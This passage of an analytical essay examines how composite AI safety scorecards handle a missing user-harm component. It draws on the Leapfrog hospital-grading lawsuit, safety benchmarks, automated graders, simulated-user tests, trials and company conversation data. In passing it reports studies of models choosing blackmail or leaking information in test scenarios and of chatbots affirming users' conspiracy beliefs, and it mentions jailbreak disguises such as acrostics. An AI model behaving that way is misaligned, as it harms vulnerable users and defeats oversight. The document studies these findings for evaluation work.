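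Using only similar systems avoids some of this. Here the systems averaging 90 and 80 are closest to A's 85, so A gets 64, the average of their scores of 72 and 56. The 2019 Cultural and Creative Cities Monitor had 1,064 missing values. It filled 37% of them with the average of cities in the same country, and the rest with the average of the three cities closest in population, GDP and employment rate. This method is easy to explain, but the builder has to decide what counts as similar, and two chatbots with similar refusal rates may treat lonely users very differently.

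Regression fits a line through the known results. In this example, each extra point on the other components corresponds to one extra point on user harm. A is 10 points above the other systems' average of 75 on those components, so its user harm score is filled in as 55 + 10 = 65. The method assumes a straight-line relationship, and the filled-in values make the components look more closely related than they are.

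A more elaborate method, expectation maximisation, fills in the missing values, re-estimates the relationships between components and repeats until the values settle. Domínguez-Torreiro recommends it only when components are correlated at around 0.6. In an example from a 2019 talent index, it gave one country about −26 on a scale from 0 to 100. The builder can raise such a value to 0, but an impossible estimate is also a reason to doubt the model's estimates that fall within the scale.

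Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with different plausible values and calculates the score each time. It is harder to explain than the other repairs in the table, but only it shows how uncertain A's total is. According to the slides, it is often unbiased even when data are not missing at random. This means it can work if the known results contain enough information about the missing one, but it can't recover a bad result that the rest of the data wouldn't have predicted.

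All of these repairs except omission work only if someone has properly measured user harm in other systems. If no one has, the builder has to leave user harm out, use a stand-in, or assign a value based on judgement, such as the worst possible score.

### The lowest score for hospitals that didn't answer

Entering the worst value for any component a company doesn't report stops companies from improving their scores by withholding data. The Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit that gives hospitals safety grades from A to F twice a year, tried this and ended up in court.

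Leapfrog uses up to 22 measures, some from Medicare data and others from a voluntary survey. If a hospital didn't return the survey and had no recent result, Leapfrog used to enter the average of similar hospitals for computerised prescribing, bar-code checks on medicines and hand hygiene. It entered the lowest performance category for a fourth measure, doctor staffing in intensive care. From autumn 2024 it entered the lowest category for all four. Such a hospital then got 15, 25, 5 and 15 points on these measures, or 60 out of 400.

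Leapfrog's defence was essentially that the data were not missing at random. The Leapfrog Group's *Final Updates to the Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade Methodology for Fall 2024* (2024) reports that hospitals answering the survey only in some years perform worse than those answering every year. It adds that a hospital whose performance has dropped may have an incentive not to report, so the average of participating hospitals would misrepresent that hospital.

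Three other survey measures had no substitute, so Leapfrog left them out and spread their weight over the rest of that half of the grade. This increased the weight of the four assigned scores. For a participating hospital, those four measures made up 24% of the whole grade, five Medicare measures made up 15%, and the three omitted measures made up 11%. Without the three, the four measures made up 24/39 of that half, or about 31% of the whole grade.

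Five hospitals in Palm Beach County sued. They had received Cs and Ds in spring 2024, then Ds and Fs after the change. On 6 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) ruled that Leapfrog's practices were unfair and deceptive under state law. The hospitals scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures when they last took part in the survey, in 2021. The average participant scored 362 in spring 2025, and no participant was in the lowest category on all four.

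The court found no persuasive evidence that hospitals were declining to answer the survey to hide poor results. Leapfrog's own chief executive had testified that the survey took two weeks of staff time, which the judge considered a good enough reason not to answer. I think this was a little too dismissive, since Leapfrog's finding about occasional participants is some evidence that hospitals that don't answer are worse. But that finding would justify an estimate somewhat below 362, not one as low as 60.

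It's less clear how much the rule affected the grades. Leapfrog's expert removed the four assigned scores, spread their weight over the available data and found that the hospitals' grades stayed just as poor. The hospitals' expert entered average scores for all seven missing survey measures and reached a different conclusion. The court said the evidence was inconclusive.

The two experts had made different assumptions about the missing values. Removing a measure has the same effect as giving a hospital its own average on the other measures, so a hospital with poor infection figures also gets a poor implied score for hand hygiene. Entering the participants' average instead gives that hospital a good score. The Leapfrog Group also says that in spring 2025 more than 400 hospitals that declined the survey got better grades than the five that sued. Some of those 400 may have had recent survey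 results that could be used instead, but the comparison suggests that the new rule wasn't the only reason for the five hospitals' bad grades.

The judge accepted that imputation can be sound, but he objected that Leapfrog had used the low scores to push hospitals into the survey while presenting those scores to patients as actual performance. A footnote disclosed that Leapfrog had assigned a score, but an expert for the hospitals testified that it took 23 clicks to reach the footnote. Only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document that explained the method.

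The assigned scores also bypassed one of Leapfrog's own safeguards. Leapfrog doesn't grade hospitals that are missing more than six of the 12 process and staffing measures, which make up half the grade. A hospital that skips the survey is missing seven. Leapfrog assigned scores for four of those, which left three missing and allowed it to issue a grade. The Joint Research Centre's rule of thumb would also have excluded these hospitals, since they had only five of the 12 measures, or 42%.

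The order covers only the five hospitals, but Leapfrog also stopped grading other hospitals that don't participate. WUSF's *Florida hospitals surge to seventh nationally in Leapfrog's spring safety grades* (2026) reports that Leapfrog listed roughly 450 hospitals as "Grade Not Assigned" that spring. Castro's *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (2026) gives the November figure as 447. Leapfrog has appealed, and the last brief is due on 18 December 2026, according to the Eleventh Circuit's schedule in *Good Samaritan Medical Center, Inc., et al v. Leapfrog Group* (2026).

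An AI scorecard that entered 0 for A's missing component would give A a total of 63.75, five points lower than if the component's true value were at the bottom of the plausible range. This might suit a buyer who wants proof of safety before signing a contract, but the scorecard should then use the label "not demonstrated" and not imply that A did badly. A hospital knows whether it uses bar codes, but a chatbot's developer may have no good measure of user harm, in which case a worst-value rule would penalize the company for failing to supply a number that doesn't exist.

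### When leaving a component out is the better choice

In a 2013 publication quoted by the court, Leapfrog's expert panel, by contrast, wanted scores to reflect what was known about a hospital, "with no penalties for missing data". There is a good case for this approach in AI scores.

A score that leaves out components graded by judgement covers less, but readers can have more confidence in what it does cover. Outsiders can rerun a refusal test and check the result, but they can't rerun an expert's impression of how dependent a chatbot makes its users. People also widely agree that a model should refuse to help with a nerve agent, while the clinicians in OpenAI's study often disagreed about replies to people in distress. And graders who rely on judgement can treat companies unequally, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers may have done over military work.

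Including a poor estimate of the missing component can also make the total less accurate than omitting the component. An estimate that is off by e points puts the total off by w × e, while omission puts it off by w times the gap between R and m. Including the estimate is therefore better only if e is smaller than that gap. Suppose an expert panel is typically off by 15 points. For System A, with an R of 85, omission would be more accurate than the panel if the true value were above 70, and less accurate if it were below.

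This is a weak argument for omission in A's case. Even a crude guess of 50, the middle of A's range, is closer to the truth than the 85 that omission implies whenever the true value is below 67.5, which covers more than three quarters of the range. For B, the middle of the range is 70 and omission implies 75, so it makes little difference which one the builder uses. Errors affect the ranking only if they differ between systems. A panel that is 10 points too harsh on every system leaves the order unchanged, but one that is too harsh only on A can change it.

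Omitting a component is therefore most defensible when it is missing for every system, the score's name matches the remaining components, and the available estimates are worse than the one implied by leaving it out. It also depends on the reader's decision. A company choosing a model to process invoices loses little if the score ignores emotional dependence, but a school choosing a chatbot for teenagers would need to look elsewhere for evidence about it, and might reasonably choose B over A.

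## Model tests as stand-ins for harm

The builder can fill the empty user-harm row with results from a test that seems related. Suppose System A refuses 95% of requests for self-harm methods and System B refuses 85%. A's total becomes (90 + 80 + 85 + 95) / 4 = 87.5, and B's becomes 77.5. But A's true value for protection from user harm is at most 80, so the stand-in is at least 15 points too high. Leaving the row out implied a value of 85, which was also too high but closer to the true value. The stand-in therefore makes A's total less accurate than omission did, even though it is a real measurement.

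### From a test prompt to a harm

A model that fails a test harms somebody only if several other things happen too. People have to make similar requests in ordinary use, the model has to fail in the same way, the user has to act on the answer, and the consequences have to be serious. The expected harm is roughly a product:

expected harm = conversations × share with such a request × failure rate × share of users who act × average severity

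Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a week and 0.1% of them contain a certain kind of request. If the model answers 5% of those requests badly and 10% of the people who get a bad answer act on it, five people a week do something dangerous (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1). A benchmark normally measures only the rate of bad answers, which is 5% in this example.

Even that figure depends on how the test words its prompts. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) rewrote the prompts of an older safety test and ran both versions with the same automated grader. On a scale where 1 means that the model always refuses, Kimi K2 dropped from 0.81 on the old prompts to 0.62 on the new ones, while Grok 4.3 only dropped from 0.74 to 0.72, which reversed which of the two looked safer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, but only because their developers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached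 the model. A customer with the same filter gets that protection, but the score doesn't measure how either model would handle a request that the filter missed.

The mix of prompts in a test also differs from the mix in actual use. A jailbreak test consists entirely of attacks that most people never attempt. Other requests are scarce in tests. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that self-harm and suicidal ideation together made up less than 0.7% of the queries in the health benchmarks it examined. Only nine of the 73 queries about suicidal ideation came from conversational benchmarks, even though people use chatbots through conversation.

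Most tests have no user, so they can't measure whether someone would act on an answer. A person who gets bad advice about medication might check it with a pharmacist or follow it that evening. The chain from failed reply to harm also leaves out harms that start another way, such as when a bare refusal hurts someone in distress. Severity is usually lost too, because an insulting joke and a lethal dose count as the same failure on a pass-or-fail test.

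Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, work through such a chain for copyright, where the harm has a price. They estimate that:

- GPT-4 Turbo fails on about 0.6% of jailbreak attempts to extract protected text;
- about 1% of real conversations contain a known jailbreak;
- about one alleged infringement in 500 leads to a lawsuit;
- a platform with 1,000 daily users gets about 3.65 million queries a year;
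- typical damages are $31,591.

The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. They present it as an illustration, and several of the inputs are stand-ins. The 1% covers jailbreaks for any purpose, and the one in 500 comes from dividing the number of US copyright lawsuits by the number of takedown notices. The errors also multiply, so if three of the factors could each be off by a factor of three, the product could be off by a factor of 27. For depression or dependence, there isn't even an equivalent of the takedown notices or the damages.

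### What 210 safety benchmarks test

The same paper reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks. The researchers searched a preprint library and major conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness for papers that mentioned benchmarks and terms such as safety, bias or privacy. They read the abstracts to remove irrelevant papers, then classified the benchmarks in batches. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure.

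Two of the researchers first classified ten items independently and discussed their disagreements. The team then revised the rules and divided up the benchmarks, with a second person checking each assignment. Some of the results were:

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass or fail rates | 166 | 79% |
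| Uses isolated exchanges of one prompt and one reply | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends. They stopped sampling when they saw no new patterns rather than drawing a random sample, so the true share of pass-or-fail benchmarks might be 70% or 85%. But principled severity scales would still be uncommon after allowing for any plausible sampling error.

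A benchmark that tests only known risks can still be a good one. The 81% becomes a problem when a composite score treats these benchmarks as evidence of general safety. Only two of the 210 benchmarks looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Before the first reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions, a scorecard built from predefined risks would probably have omitted that risk.

### Correcting for how often people ask

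Yu and colleagues propose a partial correction. It multiplies a model's failure rate by the prevalence of a category, meaning how often that kind of content occurs in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. Its refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024*, which has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories and was later updated as AIR-BENCH Live. The prevalences are the shares of turns (single messages) that an OpenAI classifier flagged in *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million conversations that people had with OpenAI models through a free, anonymous website.

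| Category | Refusal rate as printed | Prevalence | Result as printed | Result from printed inputs | Result with the appendix's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |

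The last two printed results don't match their inputs. For violence, (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, and for sexual content, (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 is about 0.0090. The paper's appendix instead lists refusal rates of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence. Those rates give 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence, so the main table appears to have swapped both the refusal rates and the results of these two rows. The text repeats the mistake by using violence as its example of high exposure.

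Even with the mistake corrected, the method shows that categories with similar refusal rates can have very different exposures. The four refusal rates are all above 0.8, but the estimated exposure per million turns is about 11,500 for sexual content and only 11 for self-harm. If a composite added up the four exposures, sexual content would make up 90% of the total. A single exposure to self-harm content would have to do about 1,000 times as much harm as one to sexual content for the two categories to do equal harm overall. The formula can't be used to check whether it does, because it estimates only exposure.

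The estimate of exposure is also uncertain. The WildChat paper warns that anonymity may have attracted people with toxic requests. In ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share, the same classifier flagged only 0.08% of turns as sexual, compared with 5.93% in WildChat. Using ShareGPT's figure would cut the exposure from 11,500 per million turns to about 155. The estimate also depends on the classifier. OpenAI's flagged 6.05% of WildChat's user turns as toxic and Detoxify flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both.

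The two halves of the formula also measure different things. AIR-Bench uses prompts with a clear harmful intention, while a classifier may flag an innocent question about sex. The refusal rate counts only clear refusals, so an evasive answer that helps nobody still counts as exposure. The model may behave differently on test prompts than on real people's messages.

Yu and colleagues write that the correction preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same prevalence, but not necessarily when categories are added together. In their figures, Claude 3 Opus has a higher average refusal rate across the four categories than Llama 3 8B (0.851 compared with 0.829). But Llama refuses more sexual requests, and weighting by prevalence puts it ahead, with a summed exposure of about 13,700 per million turns compared with 20,000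 for Opus.

The researchers extend the idea to US teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. They combine test results with estimates of how many teenagers do this, which chatbots they use, how common each problem is and how severe it is. In scenarios about suicide attempts that result in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol because the calculation gave ChatGPT 59% of the market and Claude 3%. Dividing the burden by the number of interactions reverses the comparison, with Claude's figure about one and a half times higher. A regulator interested in total harm might reasonably care most about the total burden. A parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per interaction, and would be misled by a composite score if its developers didn't disclose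 that they had multiplied by market share.

### Whether a test measures what it is named for

A test has construct validity if it measures what its name implies or its users claim. For a test called "protection from user harm", differences in scores have to come from differences in how well systems protect users. Test makers often leave this connection unclear. Rismani and colleagues found little documentation of how the measures they collected relate to harms that users experience. One developer interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) said it was generally unclear what a good or bad result on a safety benchmark meant.

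Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, checked whether the results of HELM Safety, one of the benchmark collections used by the Future of Life Institute, reflect even a simple quality, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of its five datasets might plausibly measure this tendency. On three of them, average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passed almost every item, so these datasets could hardly distinguish between models.

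The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 0.67. If a single tendency explained the results, one number per AI model and the difficulty of each item should predict most passes and failures. The researchers fitted statistical models to results from 81 AI models on 398 items and tested them on results they had held back. The best version with one number per AI model had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. A version with separate numbers for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258.

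HarmBench is itself a small composite, since about a quarter of its items concern copyright and half are direct harmful requests. A model that reproduces every protected text but refuses everything else would score about 75%. So would a model that complies with half of the direct requests and refuses everything else, though most people would consider it much more dangerous.

A builder can check a stand-in for user harm in three ways:

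- **Correlation with outcomes.** Systems that do better on the test should have users who come to less harm, after allowing for differences between the users.
- **Sensitivity to real changes.** If a developer makes a change that reduces harm, the result should improve, and if a change only teaches the model to recognise test prompts, it shouldn't. A test that nearly every model already passes can't show much improvement.
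- **Stability across user groups.** The result should mean the same thing for teenagers and adults, or for speakers of different languages. In AIR-BENCH Live, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 on English prompts but 0.53 across four languages, so its English result would be too favourable for many users.

Checking a correlation reliably requires more systems than most scorecards have. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) at first found a strong negative correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety measures on seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, so even with perfect figures on user harm for all nine, a strong correlation with a benchmark could easily be a coincidence.

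### Safetywashing and what came after it

A test can also fail as a stand-in for harm because it accurately measures something else. For instance, a test that requires a model to recognise dangerous situations partly measures how well the model understands what it reads. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks tracked general capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

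Later work found a less uniform pattern. Wang and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The main R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability therefore depends on which result the builder uses.

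A model can also earn a high score on R-Judge's main measure without distinguishing safe cases from unsafe ones. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

Wang and colleagues also found that model rankings differed greatly between the benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but was the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's safety score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes and doesn't count refusals separately, so a weak model can score well by trying and failing. Lower capability can then raise the safety score, the opposite of the pattern that Ren and colleagues described.

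More capable models can behave less safely. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to commit blackmail or leak information, those with more knowledge tended to behave worse (the correlation between knowledge and safe behaviour was −0.44). *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agents, concludes that improvements in capability and safety are only partially correlated.

A test can correlate with capability and still be valid, because a more capable model may be better at noticing that someone is in danger. But a builder should check whether the test adds information that a capability benchmark wouldn't, and the answer can change with each generation of models.

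### Errors by automated graders

Most of these tests produce far too many replies for people to read, so another AI model grades them. If the grader makes mistakes, the measured share of unsafe replies is:

measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a grader catches 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If a model gives unsafe replies 2% of the time, its measured rate will be 6.5%. If its developer halves the true rate to 1%, the measured rate drops only to 5.75%. Anyone who knows the grader's error rates can recover the true rate: (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05) = 0.02. This works only if the error rates are the same for every model and every kind of prompt.

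Model tests often aren't good stand-ins for harm. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automated graders on 37,660 replies to Chinese prompts. On prompts disguised to get past safeguards, no grader had both the highest detection rate and the lowest false-alarm rate, so choosing a grader meant trading missed unsafe replies against false alarms. Reliability varied with the subject and the type of disguise, and all seven graders detected fewer unsafe replies when the disguise was an acrostic. Several AI models together produced the reference labels, and human experts checked only samples of them, so some apparent grader errors may be labelling errors.

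Graders can also be too harsh. In *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), graders based on language models tended to overrate the harmfulness of replies that agreed to a dangerous request but contained nothing useful. A model that often answers "Sure" and then rambles would get a worse score than it should.

### Tests with simulated users in distress

The tests that come closest to measuring user harm now use simulated people. One AI model plays a user with a particular problem and talks to the chatbot for several turns, and a second model grades the chatbot's replies.

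In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 such conversations with nine chatbots. They created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky. Concerning behaviour was highest with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and lowest with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. It also increased as conversations went on. Some replies that would support most people became harmful when they reinforced a particular user's problem.

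Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is clearly harmful. GPT-5 was next with 3.02. Anthropic's own models had played the users and graded the replies, so the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9, still the lowest but closer to the others. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, and conversations lasted at most ten turns, so the results can't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use or what happens after months of daily conversation.

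Other tests focus on particular dangers. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) evaluates VERA-MH, which grades whether a chatbot notices a risk of suicide, asks about it, directs the user to human help, stays supportive and respects the limits of its role. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote scenarios about adolescents and varied how much the teenager disclosed, whether they accepted help or how they reacted to a refusal. Varying disclosure matters because a chatbot may respond well to a clear statement of suicidal intent but miss a hint.

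The researchers have checked these tests mainly against the opinions of clinicians:

| Test | Agreement among clinicians | Agreement between automated grader and clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 0.41 (correlation) | 0.49 (correlation) |
| VERA-MH | 0.77 (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.81 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

These are different statistics, so they aren't directly comparable. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. VERA-MH's clinicians had a detailed rating form and trained together, which probably increased their agreement. All six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

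Researchers have also checked whether the simulated users are believable. Clinicians found 80% of the exchanges in Weilnhammer and colleagues' test at least broadly plausible, but gave VERA-MH's simulated users mixed ratings. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), participants rated the realism of simulated patients significantly above the midpoint of the scale.

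None of this establishes that a better test result means less harm. Even if clinicians all agree that a chatbot should give a suicidal person a crisis number, their agreement doesn't show that the person will call it or be safer afterwards. Nobody seems to have validated such a test against what later happened to users, though a company could have done so privately. *DistressBench* (2026), a test written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, states that it doesn't measure real-world harm and that a high score doesn't justify releasing a mental-health product.

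The tested system may also differ from the one people use. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) notes that a group of 2025 mental-health benchmarks tested models through developer APIs. Companion apps add their own instructions and may be designed to keep people talking, so the same model could behave worse in the app than in the test.

A proper validation would compare test results for many chatbots, or many versions of one, with the later wellbeing of similar people who used them. Until that is done, a builder could use one of these tests to fill the missing row for System A and System B, but should label the component "simulated response to distress", not "protection from user harm". Such a test is still a better stand-in than a refusal rate because it at least measures how a chatbot treats a vulnerable person.

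## Evidence from users and society

Filling in the user-harm row for System A properly would require comparing how its users fared with how they would have fared without it. The difference is the harm or benefit A caused. Nobody can observe the same person both ways, so researchers approximate the comparison with randomised trials or use less direct evidence, such as counts of worrying conversations, incident records and lawsuits. A score also needs a figure for every company on the same scale, and very little of this evidence provides one.

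### Randomised trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between people who used different versions probably comes from the chatbot.

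The first version of the paper, from March 2025, gave these regression coefficients:

| Outcome after four weeks | Scale | Engaging voice compared with text | More daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

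The small advantage for voice disappeared in a revised version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, which reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions. Fang and colleagues still found worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more, but they didn't randomly assign how long anyone talked, so this result is only a correlation. Daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28, and someone having a lonely month might well talk for longer.

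The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so its results compare versions of ChatGPT with one another and do not show whether ChatGPT made anybody lonelier. Loneliness fell slightly overall in the first analysis, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain this.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a controlled trial in which participants spent three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall effect of the chatbot on loneliness, social health or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is mildly reassuring, but the trial was small. Assuming two equal groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of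 about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran much larger trials, with 3,534 people (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They made five versions of the model Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. To make them, they added a pattern called a steering vector to the model's internal activity, or subtracted it, in measured amounts. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

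On scales from 0 to 100, the relationship-seeking versions made people feel 10.3 points better understood than the relationship-avoiding versions did, and 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. People initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, but the gap had fallen to four points by the twentieth session. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

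Kirk and colleagues also measured relationship-seeking in 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. This is about the closest anyone has come to connecting a model test with effects on people, since a score's builder could test any chatbot for the behaviour and look up its effect on users in the trial. The builder would still have to decide how many points to deduct. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so making a very warm chatbot slightly cooler could increase attachment, and being sad to say goodbye isn't necessarily a harm.

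*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports a trial in which texting a random human peer every day reduced loneliness over time, while chatting with a highly supportive chatbot didn't. That result would matter to a university thinking of offering the chatbot to lonely students, but a safety score shouldn't count a lack of benefit as harm.

Longer studies without random assignment report less favorable results for chatbots. 404 Media describes one that followed more than 2,000 people for twelve months and linked higher chatbot use to more loneliness. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, explains that lonely people may turn to chatbots and then become lonelier. A year-long study may detect effects that a four-week study can't, but the people who kept using chatbots may also have differed from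 the others in unmeasured ways.

Trials are least informative about the most serious harms, because these are rare. If none of 981 participants developed psychosis, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (3/981) at the 95% confidence level. That is over four times the share of weekly users in whom OpenAI saw possible signs of psychosis or mania. To rule out a rate above 0.01%, a trial would need about 30,000 participants and no cases.

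These trials also do not rank companies, since they used different chatbots, participants and questionnaires. A trial designed for a scorecard would assign similar people to each company's chatbot and measure the same outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two chatbots, it would need about 1,570 people per chatbot, or roughly 14,000 for the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades. Such a trial would be expensive but feasible. The bigger problem is probably that companies replace their models every few months, so the results could soon be out of date.

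### What companies count in conversations

Companies can study far more people than any trial, but they see only what those people type. Besides its estimates for psychosis and suicidal planning, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Some people appear in more than one category, so adding the shares would overcount them.

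A program has to find these users, and OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. It didn't publish the program's error rates with the estimates. Besides outnumbering real cases, false alarms can make one company look worse than another whose users are equally troubled, as in this hypothetical example:

| | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| True share of users with signs of psychosis | 0.05% | 0.05% |
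| Share of real cases that the detector catches | 80% | 80% |
| Share of other users that it wrongly flags | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| Share that the company reports | 0.07% | 0.12% |
| Flagged users who are real cases | 57% | 33% |

Both detectors correctly classify more than 99.9% of unaffected users, yet Q appears to have 70% more cases than P. A scorecard that used the reported shares would compare the detectors rather than P and Q.

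Heavy use increases the chance that a user is wrongly counted. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a single flag is enough to count someone. A person who sends 100 ordinary messages a week has a 0.1% chance of being a false case, which is more than the 0.07% that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. For a person who sends 1,000 messages, the chance is about 1%. A company whose users send more messages would look more dangerous for that reason alone.

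Even a perfect detector of these symptoms wouldn't show whether the chatbot had caused them. OpenAI points out that some people in any large population have such symptoms. To estimate harm, it would have to take the share of users who show signs of them and subtract the share of similar people who would have shown the same signs without ChatGPT, and nobody has that second figure. If a chatbot is good at supporting people in distress, more of them might confide in it, which would raise the detected share.

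How often the chatbot responds badly in these conversations is more relevant to a safety score. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%, depending on the category. But a 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Without the starting rate, readers can't compare the result with another company's.

Anthropic's study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to describing what happens between chatbot and user. It uses 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

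Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude assured people that they really were the target of a conspiracy. The researchers also found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it, in 0.018%.

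They consider these last two figures likely lower bounds, since people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot. This is reasonable if the classifier raises very few false alarms, but if it wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, false alarms would make up more than half of the 0.018%. The validation doesn't show whether the false alarm rate is low enough. The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, this counts "severe" and "moderate" as agreement. If 1% of all conversations were moderate and the classifier rated one in twenty of them severe, it would produce a severe rate of 0.05% even if no conversations were actually severe.

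Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ between companies partly because their users differ. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of Claude's traffic. Suppose two chatbots behave identically, with a rate of 8% in relationship conversations and 0.5% in all others. If relationships make up 5% of the first chatbot's traffic and 20% of the second's, their overall rates will be 0.9% and 2.0%.

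A scorecard could correct for this by calculating each company's rate for the same mix of topics. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales so that others can make such comparisons. Some differences between users would remain, because one company's relationship conversations might involve people in much deeper trouble, but the comparison would be much fairer than one using the raw rates. User ratings would be a poor substitute because people rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average, so a score based on satisfaction could reward some of the behaviour it was meant to penalise.

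### Incidents and lawsuits

Incident records begin with something that went wrong, or allegedly did. The Future of Life Institute compiled the record for its 2026 grades from news reports, court cases, company statements and its survey. These are examples from its grading sheets:

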